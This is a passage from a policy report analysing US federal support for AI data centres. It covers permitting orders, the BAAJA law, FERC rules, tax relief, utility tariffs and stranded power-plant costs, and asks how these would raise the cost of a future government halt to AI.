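Under Section 2, projects qualify at a threshold of 100 megawatts of new electricity demand or $500 million of investment, according to Compute Law Blog, an unsigned legal guide. The section also covers the power lines, pipelines, turbines and chips that data centres depend on, and cabinet secretaries can add other projects. Under Section 3, the Commerce Secretary must start a programme of financial support, which could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and contracts to buy a project's output. The order authorises the design of this programme but provides no money for it.

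The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, including whether to grant permits. Section 5 directs agencies to find or create categorical exclusions, classes of action that need no detailed study, for data-centre projects. It also creates a presumption that federal funding below half of a project's cost does not trigger a NEPA review. Section 6 opens a federal scheme that coordinates and tracks large permits, which Compute Law Blog credits with saving roughly 18 months.

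Sections 7 and 8 cover pollution, endangered species and wetlands. The Army Corps of Engineers has since extended a nationwide permit, which approves a class of minor work in advance, to AI data centres that fill small areas of wetland. Section 9 contains a request that the Interior, Energy and Defense departments offer federal land.

A successor could revoke all of this in a day, as Trump showed when Section 4 cancelled an order President Biden had signed six months earlier. Biden had also told the Defense and Energy departments to offer sites for AI data centres, on condition that developers supplied clean power. Trump kept the plan to use federal sites but dropped the condition. NEPA rules have changed in the same way. Trump limited reviews in his first term, Biden restored much of what Trump had removed, and Trump cut them back again, according to The Independent's *With AI plan, Trump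 keeps chipping away at a foundational environmental law*.

The permits that agencies grant under the order, and the data centres that companies build with those permits, are more durable than the order itself. A successor could revoke the order, but doing so would not remove data centres already built.

A separate proposal from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would strengthen this effect. On 11 May 2026 the agency proposed letting companies begin building data centres and other large facilities before they obtain air-pollution permits, according to *Clean Air Act Rollback Proposal Would Harm People's Health*, published by the environmental group NRDC. NRDC lawyer John Walke objects in *EPA Plan Allows Data Centers and other Polluters Build First* that the owner will have sunk hundreds of millions of dollars by the time anyone knows the health effects, so that "reversing course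 becomes a lot harder". By the same lock-in argument, a regulator who would have refused a permit before construction might hesitate once the campus is half-built, because refusing would then cost the owner billions.

The government has also gone to court for the industry. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil-rights group, sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that the company ran gas turbines for a data centre without the proper air permits. In June the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the suit (Coleman 2026, in Lawfare). A later administration could drop that position, but by then the turbines might have run for years.

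### Leases of federal land

The first test of the land policy is near Boulder City, Nevada. In 2023 the Bureau of Land Management gave a subsidiary of a Texas hedge fund a permit for a solar farm. In June 2026 it amended the permit to allow a data centre, and decided that the solar farm's environmental review would cover both. Officials cited the July 2025 order, according to The Spokesman-Review's *A legal shortcut greenlit a data center on public land*. The last federal rent the company disclosed for its plot, in 2023, was $1,207.67. The company had also been seeking a lease on city-owned land, which would have brought Boulder City an estimated $2.3 million a year in rent and taxes.

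The project is 167 megawatts, about a sixth the size of the example campus. Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeal Challenges Public Lands Data Center in Nevada* calls it the first data centre the government has approved on public land. The group and the Sierra Club appealed, and the Interior Department's appeals board put the approval on hold, as Common Dreams' *Federal Panel Halts What Would Be First Data Center on Public Lands* reports.

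More projects on public land may follow. NRDC's *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* counts more than 35 proposals. If all of them matched the Nevada project, they would total 5.8 gigawatts and cost about $240 billion at the example's prices. That would be a large addition to the buildout, but the proposals don't bind anyone. The Energy Department also chose four of its own sites in July 2025, at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, and invited developers to use them.

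A later government could stop offering federal land for data centres and decline to renew existing leases. Ending a lease early, when the tenant had kept its terms, could bring a claim for damages. But the government can write conditions into a lease before signing it, such as a right to end AI training on the site. It has no such contractual right on private land.

### The permitting law of December 2026

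On 3 December 2026 Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which 46 House Democrats supported, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects*. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill* calls it the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. The act will stay in force until Congress changes it, unlike the 2025 order.

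The act limits which decisions need an environmental review. NEPA now applies only where the agency finds that it has substantial control over the project, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *BAAJA Delivers Long-Awaited Federal Permit Reform* (2026). Federal financial assistance generally does not require a review if the agency lacks predominant control over how the recipient uses it. A loan for a power plant could therefore go ahead without a NEPA review.

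Where a review is still needed, the limits remain one year for a shorter environmental assessment and two years for a full impact statement. Agencies could previously extend these limits after consulting the applicant. The bill senators introduced in September required the applicant's permission, according to Cato Institute's *America's Private Sector Is Ready to Build* (2026). It also barred the head of an agency that was 60 days late from travelling more than 25 miles on official business. Agencies in most cases have 120 days after the review to decide, according to CONTRACTOR's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*.

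The act also makes it harder to challenge a permit in court. Opponents generally have 150 days to sue, down from six years under general administrative law, according to Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026). If the agency invited comments, the challenger must have raised the issue in a sufficiently detailed comment. The challenger must also allege direct harm that has happened or is imminent, so an agency's procedural error alone may no longer support a case.

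A challenger who wins now gets less than before, because the court usually has to send the decision back to the agency, which has up to 180 days to correct it, and building can continue in the meantime. NRDC quotes former federal judge David Tatel's warning that such cases will become "futile". Six months can matter a great deal for a data centre because the value at risk rises steeply when the chips arrive.

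Opponents can still sue under other laws. Arnold & Porter's *Fast Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026), written before the act passed, describes a growing number of suits under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, and suggests that lighter permitting may backfire on developers who have no plan for dealing with the public. BAAJA limits some claims over wetlands permits but leaves many other claims unaffected.

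How much all this helps data centres depends on how many of them need federal approval. A developer who buys private land without protected wetlands or species may need none. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) ranks community support first among the factors that decide whether a data centre gets built, followed by state and local zoning and permits. The act does let developers fill up to two acres of wetland and other waters without an individual permit, four times the old limit, according to NRDC. The act's larger effect is probably on the gas pipelines and transmission lines that supply the sites. NRDC says companies can now expand a pipeline within its existing corridor without further environmental review.

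The deadlines also limit what the act can do before the next president takes office. The September bill gave an agency 60 days to check an application and another 60 to decide what kind of review it needed, according to National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026). If a developer applied on the day Trump signed the act and every step took the maximum time, the permit would arrive in August 2028 after a short assessment, or in July 2029 after a full statement, and construction would follow. Most data centres that the act speeds up from the start will therefore open under the next president. Projects already waiting for a pipeline, a power line or a wetlands permit could benefit much sooner.

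The act also limits what a successor can undo. With some exceptions, agencies may not revoke most federal permits that were in effect on or after 6 November 2026. NRDC calls these "forever permits".

### Who must pay for the power

BAAJA also requires new data centres either to have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own supply, the Associated Press reports in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026).

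The bill charges each large customer its incremental cost, which is everything the utility must spend only because that customer connected, including new power plants, storage and wires. According to Legal 500, the September version applied this rule to data centres of 20 megawatts or more, counting the combined demand of sites under one owner. The utility must take financial security or a contribution from such a customer before building anything for it, and the customer must keep covering the cost if it leaves early. Financial Express' *Who pays for AI?* describes a weaker House bill, which passed 417 to 3 in September and would only have required states to consider rules of this kind.

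After a halt, these terms would determine who paid for a substation that was no longer needed. Households could have borne part of the cost under the old arrangements, but the new ones let the utility claim it from the data centre or draw on the security. A halt would therefore cost the public less and the owner more. If Colgan and colleagues are right that concentrated losers organise more easily than dispersed ones, the rule could strengthen owners' resistance to a halt while weakening the objection that a halt would raise everyone's bills.

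The protection covers only data centres that connect after the act took effect. NRDC notes that other customers may still pay more because data centres push up wholesale electricity prices, gas bills and the cost of equipment. A separate provision requires the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission between states, to write new pricing rules for the grid. On the September timetable, the commission would have 270 days to revise its policy, another 270 to propose a rule and a year to finish it, so the final rule might not appear until May 2029.

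### FERC and the queue for electricity

FERC had already acted on a different problem, how long data centres wait for power. On 18 June 2026 all five commissioners voted to make the six largest interstate grid operators justify or revise several rules for large customers. These operators supply about 200 million people, according to *US energy regulator moves to speed up data center projects* (Deutscher, 2026).

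The orders push the operators to process requests for transmission capacity faster. They give priority to flexible loads, meaning customers that can cut their use when the grid is under strain, for example by moving training to the night. They also cover data centres that share a site with their own power plant. Such a data centre can open without waiting for a new transmission line, but if it closes, the plant may have no other customer nearby.

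A successor would need longer to change these rules than to change an executive order. To change them, FERC has to open a proceeding, hear evidence and defend its decision in court. The commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, so a new president can name a different chair at once but normally has to wait for vacancies to appoint new commissioners. A change would apply mainly to customers still in the queue, because those with signed connection agreements would usually keep them.

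The order in which customers connect could matter more than the total. If a rule change lets a campus open in 2028 instead of 2030, the next president inherits an operating site full of chips rather than an empty field or a half-finished building. The change might make a halt in 2029 much more expensive without affecting the eventual size of the buildout.

### Tax relief

The largest federal benefit to the companies is probably a change in when they pay tax. A company can normally deduct the price of a chip from its taxable profit in instalments over several years. Bonus depreciation lets it deduct some or all of the price in the first year. Under an earlier law, the share deductible in the first year was due to fall to 20% in 2026 and to zero in 2027. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 restored it to 100% and made it permanent.

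At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting the $28 billion of computing equipment at the example campus saves the owner $5.9 billion in tax, whatever the depreciation schedule. On the ordinary five-year schedule, the owner would save only $1.2 billion of that in the first year. Full bonus depreciation moves the other $4.7 billion into the first year too, which is worth about $0.9 billion at the example's discount rate of 10%, or 2% of the cost of the campus.

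Assuming again that two thirds of the $801 billion the five large companies are forecast to spend in 2026 goes into computing equipment, and that all that equipment qualifies for the deduction, they would postpone roughly $90 billion of tax. The delay would be worth about $17 billion to them. This estimate is too high, because some of the spending is abroad and a company needs enough profit to use the deduction. Laboratories that lose money gain little directly, although the owners they rent from may pass on some of the benefit.

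Congress could end the relief for future purchases, but it would almost certainly not take back deductions that companies had already claimed. The relief also gives the Treasury a financial stake in keeping old chips running. After three years, the campus's computing equipment would still have $16.0 billion of earnings ahead of it and no deductions left to set against them. A shutdown at that point would cost the Treasury up to $3.4 billion in tax.

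### Loans, guarantees and shares

Federal lending goes mostly to the electricity supply. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. In July 2026 the department finalised a $3.26 billion loan for roughly 100 transmission projects in Texas, according to *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (Patteson, 2026). In October 2026 it announced more than $14 billion for nuclear projects.

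The figures cover money at different stages. An announcement may only state an intention. In a conditional commitment, the department promises to lend if the borrower meets certain terms. The money is committed when both sides sign the final agreement, but it is disbursed only as the borrower draws it, often over years of construction. The Texas loan had reached a final agreement by July, which does not show how much the borrower had drawn. The loan and the nuclear announcement total about $17 billion, but that total does not measure federal spending.

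A new administration can cancel federal loan support much more easily before the final agreement is signed than afterwards, if the borrower is keeping to the terms. In July 2025 the Energy Department cancelled a conditional commitment, made under Biden, to guarantee $4.9 billion of borrowing for the Grain Belt Express transmission line.

A loan is also worth less to the borrower than its face value, because the borrower has to repay it. If the federal interest rate on the Texas loan were one percentage point below the market rate, the borrower would save about $33 million in the first year. The government's main risk is default. A transmission company collects its charges from many customers, so it could probably repay even if some data centres closed. A new power plant whose only customer is a data centre would be a riskier borrower, and a halt could leave taxpayers with part of the loss.

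Public ownership has so far had little to do with data centres. The government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The armed forces became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, and the administration planned to buy into more mining firms, according to Heatmap's *Trump's Executive Order Banning Wind Ruled Illegal*. A halt might reduce the value of the Intel shares, but the loss would be tiny relative to the federal budget. A large stake in a laboratory or a hyperscaler would be different, because the government would own part of what it was closing.

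A federal backstop would commit the country more firmly than any of these loans does. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips, but she withdrew the remark within a day. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. But in October OpenAI had asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centres and servers.

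A federal loan guarantee would oblige the government to pay lenders if the borrower could not. If the government ordered a halt that caused a default, it would also have to cover the debt. Even without a guarantee, lenders may act as if they had some protection if they think the companies have become too important to fail. That belief would enlarge the buildout without legally obliging the government to pay.

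### What companies would have built anyway

Federal money is small compared with private spending. The Texas loan and the nuclear announcement together equal about 2% of what the five large companies expect to spend in 2026, and the borrowers will draw the loans over several years. The tax relief is worth roughly another 2%. Companies had also planned much of the buildout before these measures existed. In February 2025, five months before the tax law and the permitting order, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expected to spend about $320 billion that year.

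A 2% discount might still raise spending by more than 2%. Eric Zwick and James Mahon (2017) compared industries that gained more from earlier rounds of bonus depreciation with those that gained less, and found that it raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% in 2001–2004 and by 16.9% in 2008–2010. But small firms responded nearly twice as strongly as large ones, and hyperscalers are among the largest firms. If chipmakers cannot produce more, a tax break may also just let them charge more. As an illustration, if all the federal money raised spending by 5%, the increase over two years at the 2026 rate would be $80 billion, the price of about two one-gigawatt campuses.

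Energy Secretary Chris Wright thinks permits matter more than money. CBS News reports him saying that over a trillion dollars of projects have their funding in line and are "just sitting there because permitting is holding them up". The Cato Institute cites a McKinsey estimate that up to $1.5 trillion of infrastructure investment was waiting for federal permits in 2025. It also cites a survey in which nearly two thirds of respondents said they would probably invest more in the United States if permits were faster and more predictable.

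These figures cover all infrastructure, so we can learn little from them about data centres in particular. A project waiting for a permit might also fail for other reasons, and people who answer a survey about red tape have an interest in the result. White House economists expect the new law to add up to half a percentage point to annual growth, but the Associated Press notes that similar earlier forecasts did not come true.

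The value of time better supports Wright's argument. At the rate the Carnegie Endowment estimates, a one-gigawatt campus that opens a year late loses more than five times what it gains from bonus depreciation. A federal rule that saved a year could therefore influence a company's decision far more than the tax break does.

Electricity seems to be the input most worth speeding up. Financial Express reports that data-centre operators asked utilities for 700 gigawatts of connections in 2025, close to the highest demand ever recorded nationwide. Many of those requests are duplicates, because developers apply in several places and build in one. Even so, if faster grid connections let 5 gigawatts of data centres open before January 2029 instead of later, about $205 billion of campuses would be put at risk in a halt. There is no comparable figure yet for the effect of the FERC orders.

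Federal policy has also delayed new electricity supply. In December 2025 the administration suspended work on five offshore wind farms with a combined capacity of about 5.8 gigawatts, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast* (2026). Courts let construction resume in the following weeks, but the developers lost time and got no compensation. Tariffs on imported steel, copper and electrical equipment also raise construction costs. Testing premise 1 fairly requires subtracting these effects from the help companies receive.

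Federal support may also have affected where companies built. Trump defended BAAJA by claiming that "China will take any Data Center that we don't want", according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*. American companies are unlikely to move their best chips to China, but without federal support some might have built more in Canada or the Gulf. If so, the support drew data centres to the United States as well as increasing the total number. A halt by the United States alone would then hurt more American counties and utilities than if those data centres had been built abroad, but the worldwide loss from an international halt would be about the same either way.

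On this evidence, federal support has probably brought the buildout forward somewhat and made it only a little larger. The case for a larger effect could become stronger by 2029, because companies have yet to buy most of the chips they are likely to own by then. Bonus depreciation and the grid rules apply to those purchases, and Congress and FERC can still change both before companies place most of the orders.

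## Power plants, grids and long electricity contracts

The chips that companies buy in 2027 and 2028 will be near the end of their useful lives by the mid-2030s, but the power plants built to run them could operate into the 2050s. Utilities commonly recover the cost of a gas plant over 30 years, and the cost of a transmission line over 40 or more. The electricity supply is probably the part of the buildout most likely to constrain several governments in a row.

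Louisiana's regulators approved the first three gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus in August 2025, at a cost of $3.2 billion. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) reports that the utility, Entergy, expected construction to take three to four years. On that schedule the plants would open between August 2028 and August 2029, so a president who ordered a full shutdown on taking office in January 2029 would strand almost their entire cost.

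Power supply costs little compared with computing. Including transmission lines and substations, Entergy's investment is about $5 billion, or $2.2 billion per gigawatt, while a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion. But the power supply loses value much more slowly than chips do. Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks fossil-fuel projects, counted about 252 gigawatts of gas plants under development in the United States in January 2026 and linked more than a third of that capacity to data centres. Developers will never build many of these plants. If they built a third of the 252 gigawatts at $2 billion per gigawatt, the plants would cost about $170 billion. After six years the plants would still have a book value of $135 billion, while chips bought at the same time would have a book value of zero.

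Meta's ten Louisiana power plants total 7.5 gigawatts, the largest such commitment by one customer that regulatory filings describe in much detail. In *Supporting strong protections for customers as state sets clear path*, Entergy Louisiana's chief executive, May, writes that Meta is "fully supporting and funding" the plants "through its contract term". The term for the first three plants is 15 years, but Entergy will pay them off over 30 years.

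A halt strands a power plant only if the data centre stops using electricity, as in a full shutdown. A compute limit would do the plant little harm if inference kept the chips busy.

### What each contract promises

A power purchase agreement is a contract to buy a plant's electricity at an agreed price for a period of years. The plant's owner signs up the buyer first, then borrows against the promised income and builds. If the buyer's data centre closes, the buyer still has to pay for the electricity, but it can sell that electricity to someone else. Its yearly loss is

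(contract price − market price) × electricity delivered

and becomes a gain if the market price is higher.

In September 2024, Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for power from the Three Mile Island reactor. The 835-megawatt unit had closed in 2019 because cheap gas had made it unprofitable, and its owner, Constellation, planned to spend about $1.6 billion restarting it. The companies have not published the contract price. If it were $100 per megawatt-hour, and Microsoft closed its data centres and resold the power at a market price of $60, it would lose about $260 million a year, which it could easily afford. A smaller buyer might default. The owner would then have to sell at the market prices that made the reactor unprofitable in 2019, though it might also receive federal tax credits.

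Contracts to supply natural gas, including gas for power plants, commonly have take-or-pay clauses, which require the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it takes delivery. If a data centre and its plant close, the plant's owner still owes the gas supplier, and can recover the money from the data centre only if their contract allows it. Contracts often excuse a party from performing when the government makes performance impossible, but they usually don't excuse it from paying, and a halt that forbids a company to run its chips wouldn't prevent it from paying for gas.

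Long contracts of this kind have failed before. American gas pipelines signed many take-or-pay deals in the late 1970s, when gas was scarce. Demand fell in the 1980s, and the pipelines could not sell all the gas they had promised to buy. They settled with producers for a fraction of what they owed. A court approved a scheme that spread gas-supply costs across almost all pipeline users. Parties later argued about this precedent before FERC in the electricity cases of the 1990s.

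A regulated utility recovers its costs in another way. It has a monopoly in its area, and a state commission sets its prices. The rate base is the money the utility has invested in plants and lines and not yet recovered through depreciation. Leaving out taxes, the revenue that the commission lets the utility collect each year is

operating costs + depreciation + allowed return × rate base

If one customer leaves, the plant built for it normally stays in the rate base, and the commission raises other customers' prices to bring in the same revenue. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) describes a legal duty to give the utility a chance to recover "reasonable and prudent projected costs" and earn a reasonable return. The order let Dominion Energy earn 9.8% on shareholders' money. A larger rate base means more profit, so utilities have a reason to build.

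Electricity customers may start paying for a power plant before it opens. Dominion asked the Virginia State Corporation Commission to let it charge customers from January 2026 for the financing costs of a $1.47 billion plant that it needs by 2030. If the data centres behind some of the demand for the plant never opened, households would already have paid some of those costs.

Shareholders bear the loss if the commission finds that the utility acted imprudently. Miller (2026) recounts in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* that South Carolina's commission refused to let a utility recover $1.962 billion it had spent on an abandoned nuclear project while withholding information from regulators. But commissions usually judge whether managers acted reasonably on what they knew, or should have known, at the time. A utility that built a plant in 2025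 could argue that nobody expected a halt. That defence will be weaker for plants begun after Congress received a bill to ban the training of the largest models.

### The terms for very large customers

A large-load tariff is meant to make the data centre pay for the investment made to serve it. *Large Load Policy Guide* (Whited, Cherry and Schadler, 2026), written for New Mexico's regulators, sets out the usual terms. They include a long contract, a minimum payment based on the power the customer has reserved, and collateral such as cash or a bank's letter of credit. A customer that leaves early owes an exit fee, which it may be able to reduce by finding another customer to take over its capacity.

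Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. A new tariff there from the utility Dominion, GS-5, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers customers that use at least 25 megawatts at a fairly steady rate. Those that sign from that date commit to 14 years, including a build-up period of up to four years. They must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generating capacity, even if they use none of it. A customer that closes owes these minimum payments for the rest of the contract. Customers must also post collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, less up to 70% for those with good credit, and Dominion releases a fourteenth of it each year.

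Other states chose different terms:

| Utility | Contract | Minimum payment | Exit fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion, Virginia | 14 years | 85% for wires, 60% for generation | All remaining minimum payments |
| AEP Ohio | At least 8 years after a build-up of up to 4 | Up to 85% | 3 years of minimum payments |
| Consumers Energy, Michigan | At least 15 years | 80% | All remaining minimum payments |

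The Ohio terms come from a summary by the law firm Vorys, and the Michigan terms come from National Law Review and Whited et al. AEP Ohio's exit fee would not cover the remaining cost of a new gas plant, but the company mainly operates power lines, so it risks less money than a utility that builds power plants.

Such tariffs have spread quickly. CoBank, a lender to rural utilities, cites a database that lists 53 proposed or approved for 2025. But they mostly protect against risks from future customers. Virginia's contract and collateral terms do not apply to anyone who signed before 2027, and customers whose service began before 2016 are exempt from the minimum charges.

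The Virginia commission limited the risk in another way, by counting only projects with signed service agreements or with construction authorisations signed or pending when it set Dominion's prices. Dominion had wanted the prices based on all the spending it forecast for data centres. In August 2026 the commission also ordered the company to work out how to charge data centres directly for the transmission lines they need, according to News From The States' *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026).

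Minimum payments also make a partial halt more expensive for the campus owner. The earlier estimate of a half-idle campus's earnings assumed that its electricity bill would fall by half. Under the Virginia tariff, the fuel cost would halve, but the owner would still pay for 85% of the wires and 60% of the generating capacity.

### A shutdown in year five

Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on a one-gigawatt gas plant and its grid connection to serve the example campus. It recovers the money over 30 years, at $67 million a year, and earns 7.5% on the unrecovered balance. That rate is about the average return Virginia allows on shareholders' and lenders' money combined, if debt costs 5%. The campus has a 15-year contract, but the government orders it to shut down permanently at the end of year five. Assume for now that nobody else wants the power.

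The utility has recovered 5 of 30 instalments, so $1,667 million is outstanding. Even if the contract had run its full 15 years, $1,000 million would have remained outstanding, because half the instalments fall due after it ends.

The capital charge (depreciation plus return) would have fallen from $192 million in year six to $147 million in year fifteen. Discounted at 7.5%, those ten years of charges are worth $1,181 million at the time of the shutdown. The other $485 million of the outstanding cost is the value, discounted the same way, of the $1,000 million that the contract never covered. If the tariff sets a minimum payment of 60%, the customer owes $709 million of the $1,181 million.

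The commission then divides what is left between shareholders and the utility's other customers. It could make customers bear the whole loss by allowing full recovery with a return, or leave it all with shareholders by refusing any recovery. A common compromise for abandoned plants lets the utility collect the balance over ten years without earning a return on it. At a 7.5% discount rate, ten equal annual payments without interest are worth 69% of the balance, so customers bear 69% of the loss and shareholders 31%.

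The table applies that compromise to five sets of terms. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and some rows add up to slightly less than $1,667 million because of rounding.

| Terms of the contract | Campus owner | Households and other customers | Utility shareholders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No minimum payment or exit fee | 0 | 1,144 | 523 |
| 60% minimum, exit fee of three years' payments | 336 | 913 | 417 |
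| 60% minimum, exit fee for the whole contract | 709 | 657 | 300 |
| The same, but the owner is bankrupt and gave reduced collateral | 300 | 938 | 429 |
| 100% minimum, exit fee for the whole contract | 1,181 | 333 | 152 |

If a utility's million customers shared the cost equally, these outcomes would add $4 to $14 a month to each bill for ten years. In practice, factories and shops would pay more than that and households less. Even the strictest terms in the table leave other customers paying some of the cost, because the contract is half as long as the recovery period. Whited and colleagues recommend an exit fee that covers all unrecovered costs.

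The collateral in the fourth row follows Virginia's formula, adjusted to a 15-year contract. A one-gigawatt customer must provide $1.5 billion. After five years the utility would still hold $1.0 billion of it, enough to cover the whole $709 million exit fee. A customer with good credit might have provided only 30% as much, so the utility would hold just $300 million at that point. Regulators allow the discount because such companies rarely fail, but a shutdown would hit every AI company at once. A firm that only rents out chips could lose all its income in a day, even if it had a good credit rating.

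The exit fee is a minor expense for the campus owner. A break-even campus that shut down at the end of year five would lose about $17 billion, and the $709 million fee would add 4% to that. Stronger tariffs therefore protect households without giving the owner much more reason to resist a halt.

### Who stands behind the contract in Louisiana

The Louisiana deal has some of the strictest terms but also some of the same gaps. Consultants to the state commission said the minimum bill covers all of the cost of the three generators while the contract lasts. But the fee for leaving early does not cover the project's full cost, because the commission's staff and Entergy could not get Meta to agree to that, according to S&P Global. Asked whether customers might have to pay off the plants after year 15, one consultant said it was possible but not likely, News From The States reports.

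Entergy's customer is a company called Laidley, which Meta owned when the commission voted. Meta then sold 80% of the project to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, and now rents the campus on the four-year leases described earlier. Miller, a lawyer for two groups that oppose the deal, argues that this has undone the protections. Laidley's new parent owns only the data centre, and Meta's guarantee has a cap and may no longer be enforceable. It is also unclear whether Entergy or the bondholders would be paid first.

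Laidley remains bound for 15 years whatever Meta does with its lease, so Miller overstates one point in saying that the commitment has shrunk to four years. Whether Laidley could pay would depend on why Meta left. If AI had become less profitable, somebody might still rent the building at a lower price. After an AI shutdown, nobody could use it for AI, and Laidley would have no rent. The commission declined to open an investigation, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*.

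### Whether somebody else can use the power

The calculation assumed that the plant became worthless, but electricity is much easier to put to another use than an AI chip, because homes, factories and electric cars all use it. If the example plant could earn $1,000 million above its running costs by selling to other buyers, the loss would fall from $1,667 million to $667 million, which the $709 million exit fee would more than cover. Virginia's commission has not yet decided how Dominion must treat money from exit fees, so customers may not receive any surplus.

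How soon other customers could use the spare power depends on how much the data centres were using. If they account for a share s of demand and all other demand grows at a rate g, the time needed to replace them is

t = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(1 + g)

According to *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026), data centres used about 4% of US electricity and could use 7% to 12% by 2028. If they all closed then and other demand grew by 2% a year, total demand would take four to six and a half years to recover. In Virginia, where data centres already use 26% of electricity, it would take 15 years. These estimates are somewhat high for a halt to AI, since many data centres run ordinary cloud services that would stay open.

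Louisiana would have more trouble. Industrial customers told the commission that the original Meta project would raise Entergy's needs in the state by about 30%. That implies existing needs of roughly 7.5 gigawatts, about the same as the capacity of the ten new plants. At 2% growth a year, demand from other customers would take 35 years to double. Entergy could sell some of the surplus to neighbouring states, as far as the transmission lines allow.

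Utilities have been postponing the retirement of coal and gas plants to serve data centres, as Gui and Dai note. If a halt to AI reduced demand, utilities could retire those plants and run the new ones, which burn less fuel. Customers would save on fuel and maintenance, but they might still owe money on the old plants, in which case part of the stranded cost would have moved from the new plants to the old ones.

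The gas plant boom of the early 2000s shows that power plants can be reused, but that investors may lose heavily in the meantime. American companies built around 200 gigawatts of gas plants in a few years, far more than the market needed. Several large owners went bankrupt, including Mirant and NRG in 2003 and Calpine in 2005. Hardly any of the plants went to waste, because creditors and new owners kept them. Use of the most efficient type rose from about 35% of capacity in 2005 to 56% in 2015, as gas became cheaper and coal plants closed. The plants were connected to the grid, so their owners could keep them until demand returned.

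A plant built beside a remote data centre without a grid connection cannot sell its power through the grid. Its owner can apply for a connection, but may wait years and have to pay for a long line to reach other customers. Otherwise the owner has to sell the equipment. Trailer-mounted turbines are easy to move, but it is harder to recover money from a large gas plant because its price also covers foundations, pipes and labour, which are worth little elsewhere.

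Turbines are scarce in 2026, so a used one would sell quickly. A national shutdown would cancel many of the orders that caused the shortage and put a lot of equipment up for sale at once. But governments that wanted to stop AI would have less reason to block exports of turbines than of chips, so foreign utilities could buy the turbines.

The plant's running costs matter too. An efficient gas plant will displace older competitors even in a weak market if gas is cheap. A reactor that needs $100 per megawatt-hour to repay its restart will not recover that cost if its power sells for $60, however good its grid connection.

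A shutdown would also make electricity cheaper for other customers. Tran cites the independent monitor of the mid-Atlantic grid, which attributed $9.3 billion of one year's price increases to demand from data centres, though some analysts blame part of that on the market's design. The saving could still exceed what customers paid for stranded plants, especially in regions where supply had been tight. Customers in Louisiana have less to gain. Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026) reports that Entergy expects its two agreements with Meta to benefit them by about $2.65 billion over the life of the agreements. They would lose much of that in a shutdown.

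### How Order 888 turned losses into claims

The United States has already had one policy change that threatened to strand power plants across the country. In the early 1990s many utilities owned nuclear and other plants whose electricity cost more than power from new gas plants, but their customers had to buy it. In April 1996 FERC issued Order 888, which required utilities to carry competitors' electricity over their transmission lines on the same terms as their own. A town that bought power wholesale from the local utility could now buy it elsewhere, leaving the utility with the expensive plant.

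Estimates of the possible losses, including those from competition for households, ran to about $150 billion. Order 888, whose text appeared in the Federal Register (1996), let utilities seek recovery of their wholesale stranded costs from the customers who left. The utility had to show that it had reasonably expected to go on serving them. FERC calculated the debt as

(R − M) × L

where R is the yearly revenue the utility had expected from the customer, M is what the released power would earn on the market, and L is the number of years for which the utility could have expected to keep the customer. In the example, R averages about $170 million over the last ten years of the contract. If the released power earned $100 million a year after running costs, the customer would owe $700 million before discounting.

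For wholesale contracts signed after 11 July 1994, FERC let a utility recover stranded costs only if the contract itself provided for them. FERC reasoned that utilities now knew customers might leave and could negotiate an exit fee. A regulator could use the same rule for AI by announcing that, after a certain date, no utility may charge other customers for a plant stranded by a halt. Utilities would then demand stronger guarantees from data centres or build less for them.

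Most of the money at stake was in sales to households and businesses, which FERC largely left to the states. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Order 888, Between the Lines* interprets the order as giving utilities a right to recover costs they had prudently incurred under the old system. California cut rates by 10%, financed by about $6 billion in bonds, and froze them for four years. It let utilities use the difference between the frozen rates and their actual costs to pay off old plants. NCPA, a free-market think tank, puts the charges for a household using roughly 500 kilowatt-hours a month at $14.78 for stranded costs and $7.13 for the bonds.

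Critics objected that customers were paying for investors' mistakes. A Cato Institute paper argued that shareholders should bear the loss because their returns had compensated them for the risk that regulation would change. The same argument applies to a halt, since Dominion's 9.8% return is well above what a risk-free investment pays. Utilities answered that leaving them with the losses would be unfair because regulators had approved the plants, required the utilities to serve everyone and capped their profits. A federal appeals court largely upheld Order 888 in 2000.

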